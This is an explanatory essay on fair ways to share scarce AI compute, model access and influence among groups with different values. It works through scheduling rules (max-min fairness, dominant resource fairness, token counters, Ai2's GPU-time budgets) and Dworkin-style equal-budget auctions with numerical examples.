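# Sharing AI compute, model access and influence among parties with different values

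## What is shared, who claims it, and why disagreement about values matters

Anyone who wants to build, use or shape an AI system needs compute, model access or influence, all of which are in short supply. Compute is processing capacity for training or running AI models, usually counted in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour). Model access is permission to use a given model, with stated limits on amount, features or purpose. Influence is how much a party's values shape the behaviour of a shared AI system. A party may be a person, a group, an organisation or a state. Although parties often disagree about what AI is for, engineers, economists and philosophers have proposed many rules for dividing compute, access and influence among them, including schedulers, auctions, bargaining schemes, review panels and lotteries, and how well a rule works depends a good deal on which of the three it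 divides.

### Compute, access and influence

Of the things being shared, compute is the most like an ordinary good. Only one group can use a chip while its training run occupies it, and an operator can divide the hours in almost any proportion. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an owner can physically keep others off the hardware and that anyone can measure how much of it each user received. It is much harder to keep people from using data, algorithms and trained models, because they are easy to copy and one person's use doesn't leave less for others.

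A share of compute can be too small to be useful, though. One company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run, roughly 175,000 GPU-hours, and could not find a suitable contract, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. With half that amount, the company might have had to train a smaller model or leave the run unfinished.

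Unlike a chip, a trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied for almost nothing. Running the model does cost money, because every query uses a chip. In early 2026, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exceeded the company's compute and contributed to frequent outages, according to the Hindustan Times. Developers also limit access because of risk. A feature that helps one customer defend a network may help another break into one, so a company can sell a model but hold back some features or forbid some uses. The developer keeps this control only while no one else has the file.

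Influence over a shared system can't be divided into units and handed out. Everyone who lives with the system gets the same behaviour, including those who argued against it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project that worked with 30 community organisations to adapt an image generator to local ideas of a good public space. Participants proposed 634 concepts, workshops reduced these to six criteria such as safety and comfort, and the project assembled 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Majority voting then turned the judgments into training targets. Evaluators favoured the adapted model more often than the original, though many of their verdicts were neutral. Those who were outvoted got the same generator as everyone else. If each organisation could have had its own generator, nobody would have needed to vote, and the dispute would have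 been about compute instead.

### Scarcity in 2026

Google makes its own AI chips, but its researchers have to compete for them with its cloud customers and its search business. In 2025, Andrew Dai, then in the company's AI lab, noticed that Gemini, Google's main model, could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get the compute to work on the problem at Google and left to found a company. He recounts this in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Dai also says that one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, said, "We are compute constrained in the near term."

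Renting elsewhere has become more expensive. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October the firm put the rise over the past year at 60%, according to the Hindustan Times story. The market then eased somewhat. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI* of 30 November, relays that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of newer Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that H200 rents had fallen 16% since early November. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), think SpaceX only brought small customers' prices close to what large customers already paid, and they see no collapse. It is too early to call the shortage over,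 and a group with no budget gains little from a discount.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owner of a chip is often not its user, and all of these companies except Meta have cloud divisions. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15% of world supply at the end of 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total supply has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

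Parties also disagree about who should decide how compute is shared. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that "there will always be a finite amount of compute", and proposed that companies build more and devote most of it to people's individual goals. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that this plan would let the companies alone choose who gets what, and prefers a legal duty to serve customers without discrimination. States both claim compute and control access to it. Since 19 November 2026, a United States rule has barred data centres abroad from supplying significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. One analyst estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that such centres had supplied about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Publicly funded science is also affected. The November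 2026 edition of the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, contained only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* attributes this to AI companies buying up the components.

### Three groups and one cluster

A company can settle disputes over chips by appealing to what its owners want, though people there still fight over them. The Hindustan Times story describes Google co-founder Sergey Brin overriding the formal allocation process for projects he thinks are important. But a public cluster, such as those some governments now subsidise, has no owner whose aims everyone accepts.

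Suppose such a cluster has 900 GPU-hours a week to give away, and three groups apply (the numbers here are invented). A health group wants to train a model that spots eye disease in clinic photographs. A minority-language group wants speech recognition for a language with 40,000 speakers. An AI-audit group wants to test widely used AI models for dangerous behaviour. The operator asks each group to rate how good various weekly amounts would be, from 0 (as good as no hours) to 100 (as good as all 900).

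| GPU-hours a week | Health group | Language group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 600 | 90 | 95 | 70 |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The health group gains little from 300 hours because it needs a big training run, while the language group gets most of what it wants from its first 300 hours.

These scores are utilities, numbers that represent how good an outcome is by one party's own values. The standard way to give them meaning is through gambles. When the health group scores 600 hours at 90, it means that it would be equally happy with 600 hours for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of all 900 hours and a 10% chance of none. The score describes only the health group's own preferences, so the table alone can't show that the language group gains four times as much from 300 hours as the health group does (80 against 20). That claim is an interpersonal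 comparison, a judgment that one party gains more than another from the same resource.

A division is Pareto efficient when no other division is better for one party and worse for none. Leaving 300 hours idle is inefficient, because some group could use them without making any other group worse off. But every division in the example that uses all 900 hours is efficient, including one that gives them all to the audit group, so efficiency is little help in choosing a division here.

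A division is envy-free when no party prefers another party's share to its own. Giving each of the three groups 300 hours is envy-free because the shares are identical. If the health group instead gets 600 hours, the language group 300 and the audit group none, the language and audit groups would both prefer the health group's share.

### Why "whoever benefits most" has no agreed answer

An operator who wants to do the most good might add up the scores and pick the division with the largest total. If hours are allocated in blocks of 300, the health group gets 600, the language group gets 300 and the audit group gets none, for a total score of 90 + 80 = 170. Equal shares would score 140.

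If the audit group instead reports its utilities on a scale that runs to 200, its column reads 80, 140 and 200. The group still ranks every amount as before and would accept the same gambles, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number doesn't change what that party wants. Yet this change of units moves 600 hours, because the largest total is now 80 + 140 = 220, with 300 hours for the language group, 600 for the audit group and none for the health group.

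The operator can require every scale to stop at 100. This makes the sums well defined, but it assumes that getting the whole cluster matters equally whichever group gets it, and nobody has argued for that. A group that cares a little about the hours and a group that could not survive without them would both score the whole cluster at 100.

It would not stop the groups from lying on the form either. A rule is strategy-proof when no party can gain by misreporting what it wants. Suppose the audit group stays within the limit and falsely claims that 300 hours is worth 95 to it, 600 hours 97, and the whole cluster 100. Equal shares now have the largest total, 20 + 80 + 95 = 195, so the audit group gets 300 hours by lying instead of none. Giving equal shares regardless of what anyone reports would be strategy-proof, but it would not account for the health group's need for a large block.

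Outright lying may matter less in practice than projects gradually shifting towards what the allocator likes. Dai says in the Los Angeles Times story that Google researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini, because "it makes leadership believe it makes more sense."

The operator could ignore the groups' reports and measure benefit from outside, but it would have to choose a measure. Years of healthy life would probably favour the health group. A count of the people affected might favour the audit group, whose tests bear on everyone who uses the models it examines, and would put the language group's 40,000 speakers last almost regardless of what they proposed. If the operator asks what will be lost for good unless somebody acts now, the language group has the strongest case, since its oldest speakers are dying. Willingness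 to pay would put every claim in the same unit, but it measures how much money a group has as well as how much it cares. These measures are all reasonable, but each already assumes a view about what is worth doing, which is what the groups disagree about.

### Two claims called pluralism

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, held, in Mushkani's summary, that human goods can be real and legitimate and still be incompatible with one another. Mushkani also cites the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang for the view that some values cannot easily be compared or lack a common unit. If that is right, the trouble at the cluster comes from the values themselves, not only from disagreement between people, and it would remain if one well-informed administrator decided alone. She could know everything about eye disease and dying languages and still have no scale on which to weigh them. Mushkani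 adds that the procedures engineers use to train and evaluate AI systems often require such a scale anyway, in the form of labels, rankings or scores, much as a grant panel does when it marks applications out of ten.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that where people are free to think for themselves, reasonable people will keep disagreeing about what matters in life. This is because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and they have had different experiences. They can disagree without anyone being ignorant or selfish. His argument leaves open whether a right answer exists.

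One can accept either claim without the other. The three groups might each believe in one supreme value but disagree about which it is, and then Rawls would be right about them and Berlin wrong about values. Or three administrators might agree that healing eyes and saving a language cannot be measured in a common unit, and still agree to split the hours evenly. The difference matters when deciding whether to hand the problem to experts. If Berlin is right, there may be no correct score to find. If only Rawls is right, the experts might find the correct score but have no way to show the losing group that they had. Lasting disagreement among the parties about what is worth pursuing, which is value pluralism in the everyday sense, is enough to cause the difficulty even if Berlin's thesis is false.

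### Objections to other people's uses, and to the rule

The textbook problem of fair division assumes that each party cares only about its own share, so party *i*'s utility *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) depends only on *x*ᵢ, the hours it receives. Parties with different values often also care what the others do, so with three parties the utility becomes *u*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). The effect of one party's use of its share on what another party values is called spillover.

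Spillovers can help or harm other groups. If the audit group finds a fault in the model on which the health group builds, the health group benefits from hours it never received. But suppose the audit group plans to publish methods for tricking medical AI systems, and the health group estimates the damage to its clinics at 15 points on its own scale. With equal shares, the health group gains 20 points from its own 300 hours and loses 15 from the audit group's 300, so it would rather the audit group's hours went unused. The division is still envy-free in the ordinary sense, because the shares are identical and the health group has no wish to swap. The health group objects to how the audit group uses its hours, which a test that only compares shares cannot detect.

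Some objections are not based on harm. The language group may hold that nobody should train a model on recordings of its ceremonies, even if no speaker would be worse off. The parties may also disagree about whether a rule should take such an objection into account.

They may differ about fairness too. One person thinks fairness means equal hours, which gives each group 300. Another thinks it means leaving everyone equally satisfied. If we interpolate between the rows of the table, that gives about 400 hours to the health group, 165 to the language group and 335 to the audit group, with each at roughly 44 points. (This also assumes that a point means the same in every column.) A third wants the largest total, which, as before, gives 600, 300 and nothing. The health group does best under the largest total and the audit group under equal satisfaction, so each can cite a respectable principle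 that favors it. An outsider will struggle to tell conviction from self-interest, but may not need to, because sincere people would find it just as hard to agree.

Putting the choice of rule to a vote leaves a similar problem, since somebody must first decide who votes and how to count the votes. Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position, is one proposed way out. The operator still has 900 hours to assign this week. Putting off the decision until the groups agree is also a way of allocating the machine, and it wastes time on the machine because unused hours can't be saved for later.

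## Scheduling rules that ignore what the work is for

The operator of the 900-hour cluster could divide the hours by formula instead of judging the three projects. Most shared computers already work this way. A scheduler, the program that picks which waiting job runs next, typically works from how much each account has requested and already used. Those numbers don't show whether a job is for an eye-disease model or a speech recogniser.

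### Max-min fairness and fair-share scheduling

Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A scheduler can compute it by raising every party's share at the same pace, stopping for any party whose request is met, and continuing with the others until the resource runs out. If the health group requests 600 GPU-hours this week, the language group 150 and the audit group 500, all three shares rise together to 150 hours, which meets the language group's request. The other two groups split the remaining 450 hours equally and finish with 375 each.

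*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of conference slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, lists two attractions of this rule. Each of *n* users can have 1/*n* of the resource if she wants that much, and nobody gains by asking for more than she needs. The health group would still get 375 hours if it requested all 900. The language group could get 300 by asking for them, but it has no use for the extra 150. The second attraction assumes that no group wants hours merely to keep them from another, which is a less safe assumption when the groups object to each other's work.

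An operator can also give the groups different weights. If the health group has weight 2 and the others weight 1, its share rises twice as fast as theirs, and the same three requests result in allocations of 500, 150 and 250 hours.

Jobs start and finish at different times, so most clusters apply the idea over weeks. Under fair-share scheduling, the scheduler keeps a running total of each account's use and favours the accounts that are furthest below their due. Old use gradually stops counting. With a half-life *h*, an account's total is

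*U* = Σ *u*ₖ · 2^(−*a*ₖ/*h*),

where *u*ₖ is the number of GPU-hours that job *k* used and *a*ₖ is how long ago it ran. Suppose the half-life is one week, the health group used 400 hours two weeks ago, and the audit group used 240 hours last week. The health group's total is now 100 and the audit group's is 120, so the health group goes first even though it has used more altogether. A longer half-life would put the audit group first.

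Without such a record, equal entitlements can produce very unequal results. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) describes two teams with the same priority and entitlement, one of which runs job after job while the other's job waits indefinitely. This can happen when one team submits small jobs and the other a large one, because whenever a few GPUs come free, there are enough for a small job but not for the large one. The company's scheduler now lowers the score of teams that have recently used more and raises the score of teams that have waited. This adjustment affects only capacity beyond the teams' guaranteed quotas.

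These rules can seem harsh to someone with an urgent project. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* tells users of Triton, a general-purpose university cluster, that staff don't free up resources for deadlines and that users who have already used the cluster heavily may get fewer resources.

### Dominant resource fairness

A job needs memory as well as processors, and two groups with equal numbers of GPUs may need very different amounts of memory. Older schedulers often divided each machine into identical slots and shared out the slots. Ghodsi and colleagues found in experiments that dividing a machine into too many slots overloaded it, while using too few left much of it idle.

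In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed comparing users by their largest share of any resource. They call this the user's dominant share, and the resource it belongs to the user's dominant resource. The rule applies max-min fairness to dominant shares. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a job for the user with the smallest dominant share.

Suppose the health and language groups share a cluster with 90 GPUs and 1,800 GB of memory, leaving out the audit group. Each health job needs 1 GPU and 40 GB, which is 1.1% of the GPUs and 2.2% of the memory, so the health group's dominant resource is memory. Each language job needs 3 GPUs and 10 GB, which is 3.3% of the GPUs and 0.6% of the memory, so the language group's dominant resource is GPUs. Both groups start with no resources allocated, and the scheduler happens to begin with a health job.

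| Job started | Health group's dominant share | Language group's dominant share |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 2.2% | 0% |
| Language | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Health | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Language | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Health | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These five jobs use 9 GPUs and 140 GB. After ten such rounds, 30 health jobs and 20 language jobs are running and all 90 GPUs are in use. The health group holds 1,200 of the 1,800 GB and the language group holds 60 of the GPUs, two thirds in each case. The remaining 400 GB is unused because no job can start without a GPU.

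The designers proved four properties, all of which show up in the example.

- Sharing beats splitting the machine. With 45 GPUs and 900 GB of its own, the health group could run 22 jobs and the language group 15.
- The division is envy-free. If the groups swapped shares, the health group could run only 5 jobs and the language group 10.
- It is Pareto efficient, because both groups need GPUs and every GPU is busy.
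- The rule is strategy-proof. If the health group claims to need 80 GB a job, each of its jobs counts as 4.4% of the memory, the scheduler starts fewer of them, and the group ends up with 18 jobs instead of 30.

All this assumes that each group needs its resources in fixed proportions. A health job with 2 GPUs and 40 GB runs no better than one with 1 GPU and 40 GB. A party's utility is *u* = min(*x*ⱼ/*r*ⱼ), where *x*ⱼ is how much it gets of resource *j* and *r*ⱼ is how much one job needs, so the resource that runs out first limits the number of jobs. Gutman and Nisan (2012) observe in *Fair Allocation Without Trade* that computer scientists almost always make this assumption, whereas economists usually study people who can substitute one good for another. They note that few systems accept a request such as "either 1000 CPUs with 2TB main memory or 2000 CPUs with 1TB main memory".

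In real AI jobs, programmers can often save memory by recomputing intermediate results, or save computation by storing them. Suppose a language job could also run on 2 GPUs and 30 GB. Switching ten of the 20 language jobs to that version would use idle memory and free enough GPUs for three more health jobs and two more language jobs. Both groups would gain, so the original division would no longer be efficient. The scheduler could find the better division only if it had information about the trade-off.

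Under this rule, adding resources can also reduce the number of jobs a group can run. If the operator doubles the memory to 3,600 GB, a health job takes up only 1.1% of it, and the rule now schedules 45 health jobs and 15 language jobs. The language group loses five jobs because the operator added memory that the group doesn't need. Ghodsi and colleagues say that no rule can prevent such losses if it is also efficient and guarantees everyone at least 1/*n* of some resource.

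### When a party has a justified complaint

Dolev and colleagues proposed a different fairness test for the same setting, and Gutman and Nisan discuss it alongside dominant resource fairness. Each party is entitled to a percentage of every resource, here 50%. A bottleneck is a resource that runs out. A party has a "justified complaint" if it gets less than its percentage of every bottleneck, and a division is fair if no party has one.

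By this test the division into 30 and 20 jobs is unfair. GPUs are the only bottleneck, and the health group gets a third of them while the language group gets two thirds. The health group can argue that its large share of the memory deprives nobody, since 400 GB is idle. The only division that leaves neither group with a complaint is about 41 health jobs and 16 language jobs. It uses up both resources, giving the health group 91% of the memory and the language group 55% of the GPUs.

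Gutman and Nisan prove that a market in which parties' budgets match their entitlements always reaches a division that is fair in this sense. But the market is not strategy-proof, as Ghodsi and colleagues show with the same proportions. If the language group claims to need 20 GB a job rather than 10, it gets enough GPUs for 18 jobs instead of 16. This may matter little to an operator who trusts the groups' reports or can measure what their jobs consume, but an operator who expects false reports has a reason to prefer dominant resource fairness.

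Neither notion requires anyone to say whether a health job is worth more than a language job, and Gutman and Nisan stress that they make no interpersonal comparisons of utility. They do have to measure bundles of hardware, though, and they point out that the largest share is only one possible measure. If the scheduler instead equalised the sum of each group's shares of GPUs and memory, it would run about 25 health jobs and 21 language jobs. Ghodsi and colleagues object that equalising this sum can leave a user worse off than if she had half the machine to herself. In their example, a user whose jobs need processors and memory equally gets only 43% of each. This is a good argument against adding the shares, but it doesn't settle whether to run 30 health jobs and 20 language jobs or 41 and 16, because both options let each group run more jobs than it could on half the machine.

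### Counting tokens on a model server

Many people never rent a GPU but send queries to a model someone else runs. Counting queries is a poor way to share the server, because one client may want a single word and another a summary of a book. Many services cap each client's queries per minute, which also wastes capacity when other clients are sending few queries.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total for each client of the tokens, or word fragments, that the model reads and writes. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens because they take more work to process. When there is room, the server takes the next query from the client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model writes, since nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If two clients always have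 queries waiting, the gap between their totals stays below a fixed limit however long they continue.

Suppose a scheduler counts each input token once and each output token twice. A clinic sends records of 1,000 tokens and gets answers of 100, so each query counts as 1,200. An auditor sends prompts of 100 tokens and gets answers of 1,000, so each query counts as 2,100. By the time each has used 42,000, the clinic has had 35 answers and the auditor 20. If both kinds of token counted the same, they would have had the same number of answers. The weight on output tokens therefore affects how much each party gets, though an operator can at least base it on measured running costs.

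When a client returns after a quiet spell, the server raises the client's total to the lowest total among those already waiting, so that nobody can save up idle time and then monopolise the machine. Fair-share scheduling on a cluster instead gives priority to an account that has been idle. The difference makes sense if a chat user needs a quick answer now and a research group needs a certain amount of computing over a month, but it makes less sense for a small organisation that uses a model heavily for one week a year.

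Later work has loosened the strict order. When several prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse the computation for the shared opening, but only if it handles them close together. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao et al., 2025) gives each client an allowance of tokens and lets the server pick the prompts that need the least computation from clients with allowance left. Service is less even across clients in the short run, but the server answers more queries in total. *Equinox* (Wei et al., 2025) measures delay as well as tokens, so two clients with equal token totals don't count as equally served if one always waited longer.

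### Ai2's time budgets

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) in October 2026, describes how the institute's researchers undermined their scheduler. About 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they want two to three times as many as there are. The old scheduler let them set a job's priority and choose whether it could be interrupted. Researchers gave up nothing by marking a job HIGH, so eventually every job that ran was HIGH and lower-priority work got no GPU time. Some researchers also started jobs that did nothing, to hold GPUs until they needed them. Engineers spent most of their support time negotiating with the owners of uninterruptible jobs on machines that needed repair.

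Ai2 tried policing the priorities, then gave important projects exclusive use of certain GPUs. This wasted hardware, because teams are ready to run experiments at different times. Runway, which makes video-generation models, handled the same problem by letting teams keep guaranteed quotas while others borrow their idle GPUs. The owner can interrupt the borrower to take them back. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) report in *No Idle GPUs* that this raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

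Ai2 went further and stopped assigning particular GPUs. It now gives out budgets of GPU time, fair shares within a hierarchy, and time slices.

A manager divides GPU time among programmes, and each programme divides its share among projects. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean account of the change, reproduces an example in which a programme has 70% of the cluster and gives half of that to one project. The project can then count on 35% of the cluster, however many other projects are queuing. Researchers use these budgets to reserve a minimum running time for a job, during which nobody can interrupt it. Afterwards the scheduler may stop the job to make room for others. A job without enough budget may still run, but without that protection. A team can still hold GPUs with an empty job, but doing so now uses up its own budget.

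Over a 30-day trial, PyTorchKR reports, teams received 98% of the GPU time they were due, and the worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90%. Previously, one debugging job in ten waited two hours or more to start, and that figure fell to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person to step in fell by 74%, because jobs on faulty machines now clear out when their minimum time ends. The share of GPUs with a job assigned was 98% both before and after, so the improvement came from changing whose jobs ran and when. (That figure can't show how much useful work got done, since an empty job also counts as occupying its GPU.)

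These are Ai2's own figures from one month, but Ai2 also reports what got worse. Interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a machine, are now protected for at most eight hours. Large jobs wait longer because free GPUs are scattered across the cluster, and Ai2 is still investigating the problem.

Ai2 now judges the worth of research at an earlier stage, when its leaders decide what percentage of GPU time to give each research effort according to its likely impact. Ai2 compares these leaders to investors. This arrangement suits an institute whose staff accept that its leaders set the strategy. The three groups at the public cluster have no such leaders, so they would have to agree on the percentages themselves or let the operator impose them.

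### How neutral the rules are

A scheduling rule is neutral in the sense that the audit group's share would stay the same if its views changed but the jobs it wants to run didn't. The operator can't cut the group's hours over an unpopular view without changing a setting that others can check. But someone has to choose the settings, and several of them directly concern what the groups disagree about.

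The most basic question is what counts as one user. Suppose all three groups want as many of the 900 hours as they can get, so max-min fairness gives them 300 each. If the audit group registers its model testers and report writers as separate accounts, each of the four accounts gets 225 hours, and the audit group gets 450 in total. Splitting accounts also increases a group's share under dominant resource fairness, as the 90-GPU cluster shows.

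| Accounts | Health jobs | Language jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One for each group | 30 | 20 |
| Language group has two | 18 | 24 |
| Health group has two | about 41 | about 14 |

The proof that the rule is strategy-proof covers lies about what a job needs but takes the list of users as given, so it doesn't rule out a group gaining by splitting in two. If both groups split, each gets the same share as before and has a reason to split again.

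A hierarchy like Ai2's limits the damage. If the operator first gives each group a third, extra accounts inside the audit group only divide the audit group's third. But the operator must still decide what counts as a group, and there may be no natural answer. The language group might include speakers of two dialects who think of themselves as separate peoples, and the audit group might be two charities that share an office. Choosing whether to count each as one group or two is partly a decision about whose purposes deserve their own share.

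Giving equal shares to people instead of groups is also defensible, since each researcher arguably deserves as much as any other. Gandivafair, a scheduler that Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, divides a cluster's GPU time fairly among active users. If the health group had six active researchers, the language group two and the audit group one, equal shares per person would give them 600, 200 and 100 hours. But the health group probably has more researchers because it has more money, and the rule would add to that advantage.

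With weights, the question of importance returns more openly. Ghodsi and colleagues describe weights as a way to reflect how important each user is, and say that max-min fairness keeps the mechanism separate from the policy. That description is fair, since the engineers have supplied a reliable way to carry out a decision that a merit panel, a manager or a vote must make. Choosing equal weights is also a decision, though perhaps an easier one to defend to a group that loses by it.

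The effect of job size is less visible. The proofs treat a share as something a party can use in any amount, but many training jobs need all their GPUs at once. Gusev (2026), in *The scheduler that starts 7 of your 8 GPU pods*, describes an eight-part job on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. Seven parts start, but there is no room for the eighth, so the seven hang while they wait for it. Operators can require all the parts to start together or not at all, which avoids this waste but may keep a large job queuing for longer. Job size also affects placement. For its 72-GPU racks, NVIDIA recommends placing jobs of 32 or more machines in blocks of 16, and smaller jobs in blocks of two to eight. In a simulation of 5,000 machines, this kind of placement kept the cluster within about 1% of the highest possible occupancy. A group whose jobs don't fit the blocks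 well may still wait longer than one whose jobs do.

Equal weekly shares of 300 hours on the 900-hour cluster suit the language group far better than the health group. The language group scores its share at 80, and the health group scores its share at 20. The operator could instead equalize hours over two weeks, with the health group taking 600 hours in the first week and none in the second, the audit group doing the reverse, and the language group keeping its 300 in both. Each group would still get 600 hours in total. If each group adds its scores for the two weeks, the health group's total rises from 40 to 90, the language group's stays at 160, and the audit group's falls from 80 to 70, so the audit group could reasonably ask why the operator chose two weeks.

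## Equal budgets, auctions and a share of compute for everyone

The audit group could object to the two-week rule because the operator moved its hours without asking. Suppose instead that each group has a right to 300 of the cluster's 900 hours every week and may lend them. The health group borrows the audit group's 300 hours this week and gives back 600 by handing over its own 300 in each of the next two weeks. Over the three weeks, the health group scores 90, compared with 60 if it had used 300 hours every week. The audit group scores 140 (0, then 70 twice), compared with 120. This again assumes that each group adds up its weekly scores. Both groups gain, the language group keeps its hours, and the operator doesn't have to judge anybody's project.

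Several proposals for sharing compute start from the same idea. Everyone gets an equal budget and spends it as their own values direct.

### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin worked out the idea in his two-part 1981 article "What Is Equality?". He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who want to share its resources fairly but plan to live in different ways. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes it, they adopt the "envy test", which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. They appoint an auctioneer, who gives everyone the same number of tokens, sorts the resources into lots and names a price for each. The survivors say what they would buy at those prices with their tokens. If a lot has several buyers or none, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again, until each lot has exactly one buyer.

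For example, the operator could offer 100 daytime and 100 overnight GPU-hours to the health and language groups, and give each group 100 credits that have no other use. The health group prefers daytime hours because its doctors check results as they come in. The language group can leave its jobs running overnight. Each group's utility is the sum of the values it places on its hours.

| Value of one hour | Health group | Language group |
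|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 3 | 1 |
| Overnight | 1 | 2 |

If the auctioneer starts by charging 0.5 credits for a daytime hour and 1.5 for an overnight hour, both groups get more value per credit from daytime hours. Each group asks for 200 daytime hours, but only 100 exist, and neither asks for overnight hours. The auctioneer therefore raises the daytime price and lowers the overnight price. When both prices reach 1 credit, the health group gets 3 points per credit from daytime hours and 1 from overnight hours, so it spends all its credits on daytime hours. The language group spends all its credits on overnight hours. Every hour now has a buyer, so the auction ends.

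The auction gives the health group a utility of 300 and the language group 200. An equal split, with 50 hours of each kind per group, would have given them 200 and 150. Both divisions pass the envy test, even though both groups do better under the auction, and Dworkin thought the test too weak on its own for this sort of reason. An equal split would pass even if the operator had spent its whole budget on chips that suit image models. The auction does better than the equal split because the groups want different things. If the language group had the health group's values, the prices would settle at 1.5 and 0.5 credits and each group could do no better than the equal split.

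A group's share also depends on who else is bidding. If the audit group joins with 100 credits and values the hours as the health group does, the daytime price rises to 2 and the overnight price stays at 1. The health and audit groups get 50 daytime hours each, and the language group still gets 100 overnight hours. Dworkin would call these shares equal, because the price of an hour reflects how much other people wanted it. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, if he is right, nobody can say what an equal share is without a market.

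### The equilibrium behind the auction

Economists call the auction's result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of a price *p*ⱼ for each good *j* and a bundle *x*ᵢ for each party *i*, where every party has the same budget *B*, and two conditions hold:

- each party's bundle is the best one it can afford, that is, the one with the highest *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) among those with Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *B*;
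- for each good, the parties together buy exactly the amount on sale.

Such a division is always envy-free, because all the budgets are equal and a party that preferred someone else's bundle could have bought it. The division is also Pareto efficient, provided that more is always better. If another division were better for one party and worse for none, the party that gained would receive a bundle costing more than *B*, since otherwise it would have bought that bundle already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least *B*. The new bundles would then cost more in total than all the budgets combined, but the goods on sale cost exactly that total, so no such division exists.

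When utilities are linear, as in the example, the equilibrium also maximises the Nash product, which is the parties' utilities multiplied together. If party *i* values each hour of type *j* at *v*ᵢⱼ and receives *x*ᵢⱼ hours of it, its utility is *u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the utilities' logarithms, and extra time of type *j* raises the logarithm of party *i*'s utility at a rate of *v*ᵢⱼ/*u*ᵢ per hour. At the maximum, this rate is the same number λⱼ for every party that receives hours of type *j*, and no higher than λⱼ for the others. Otherwise, moving a few minutes of type *j* from one party to another would raise the product.

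Now treat λⱼ as the price of an hour. Party *i* spends

Σⱼ λⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ (*v*ᵢⱼ/*u*ᵢ)*x*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ = 1,

which is the same for everyone. Each party also buys only the hours that give it the most value for its money, because *v*ᵢⱼ/λⱼ equals *u*ᵢ for the hours it buys and is no more than that for the rest. So these prices and bundles are an equilibrium with equal budgets of 1.

In the example, the two numbers are 3/300 and 2/200, both 0.01. With budgets of 100 instead of 1, this gives a price of 1 credit each, the same price the auctioneer found. The product of the utilities is 60,000, compared with 30,000 for the equal split. If ten daytime hours moved to the language group, the product would fall to 270 × 210 = 56,700.

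The product has an advantage over the sum of scores, which gave 600 hours to a different group when the audit group changed its units. If the language group writes its values as 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, every division's product becomes ten times larger and the same division still has the largest. The rule therefore needs no interpersonal comparison. (The product also turns up in bargaining theory, where parties negotiate instead of bidding.)

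The market's division depends heavily on the equal budgets, though. If the language group gave 20 of its overnight hours to the health group, their utilities would be 320 and 160. The division would still be efficient, and the language group still wouldn't want to swap, since it would value the health group's bundle at only 140. Many divisions pass both tests, so anyone defending the market's division has to explain why the parties should have equal purchasing power.

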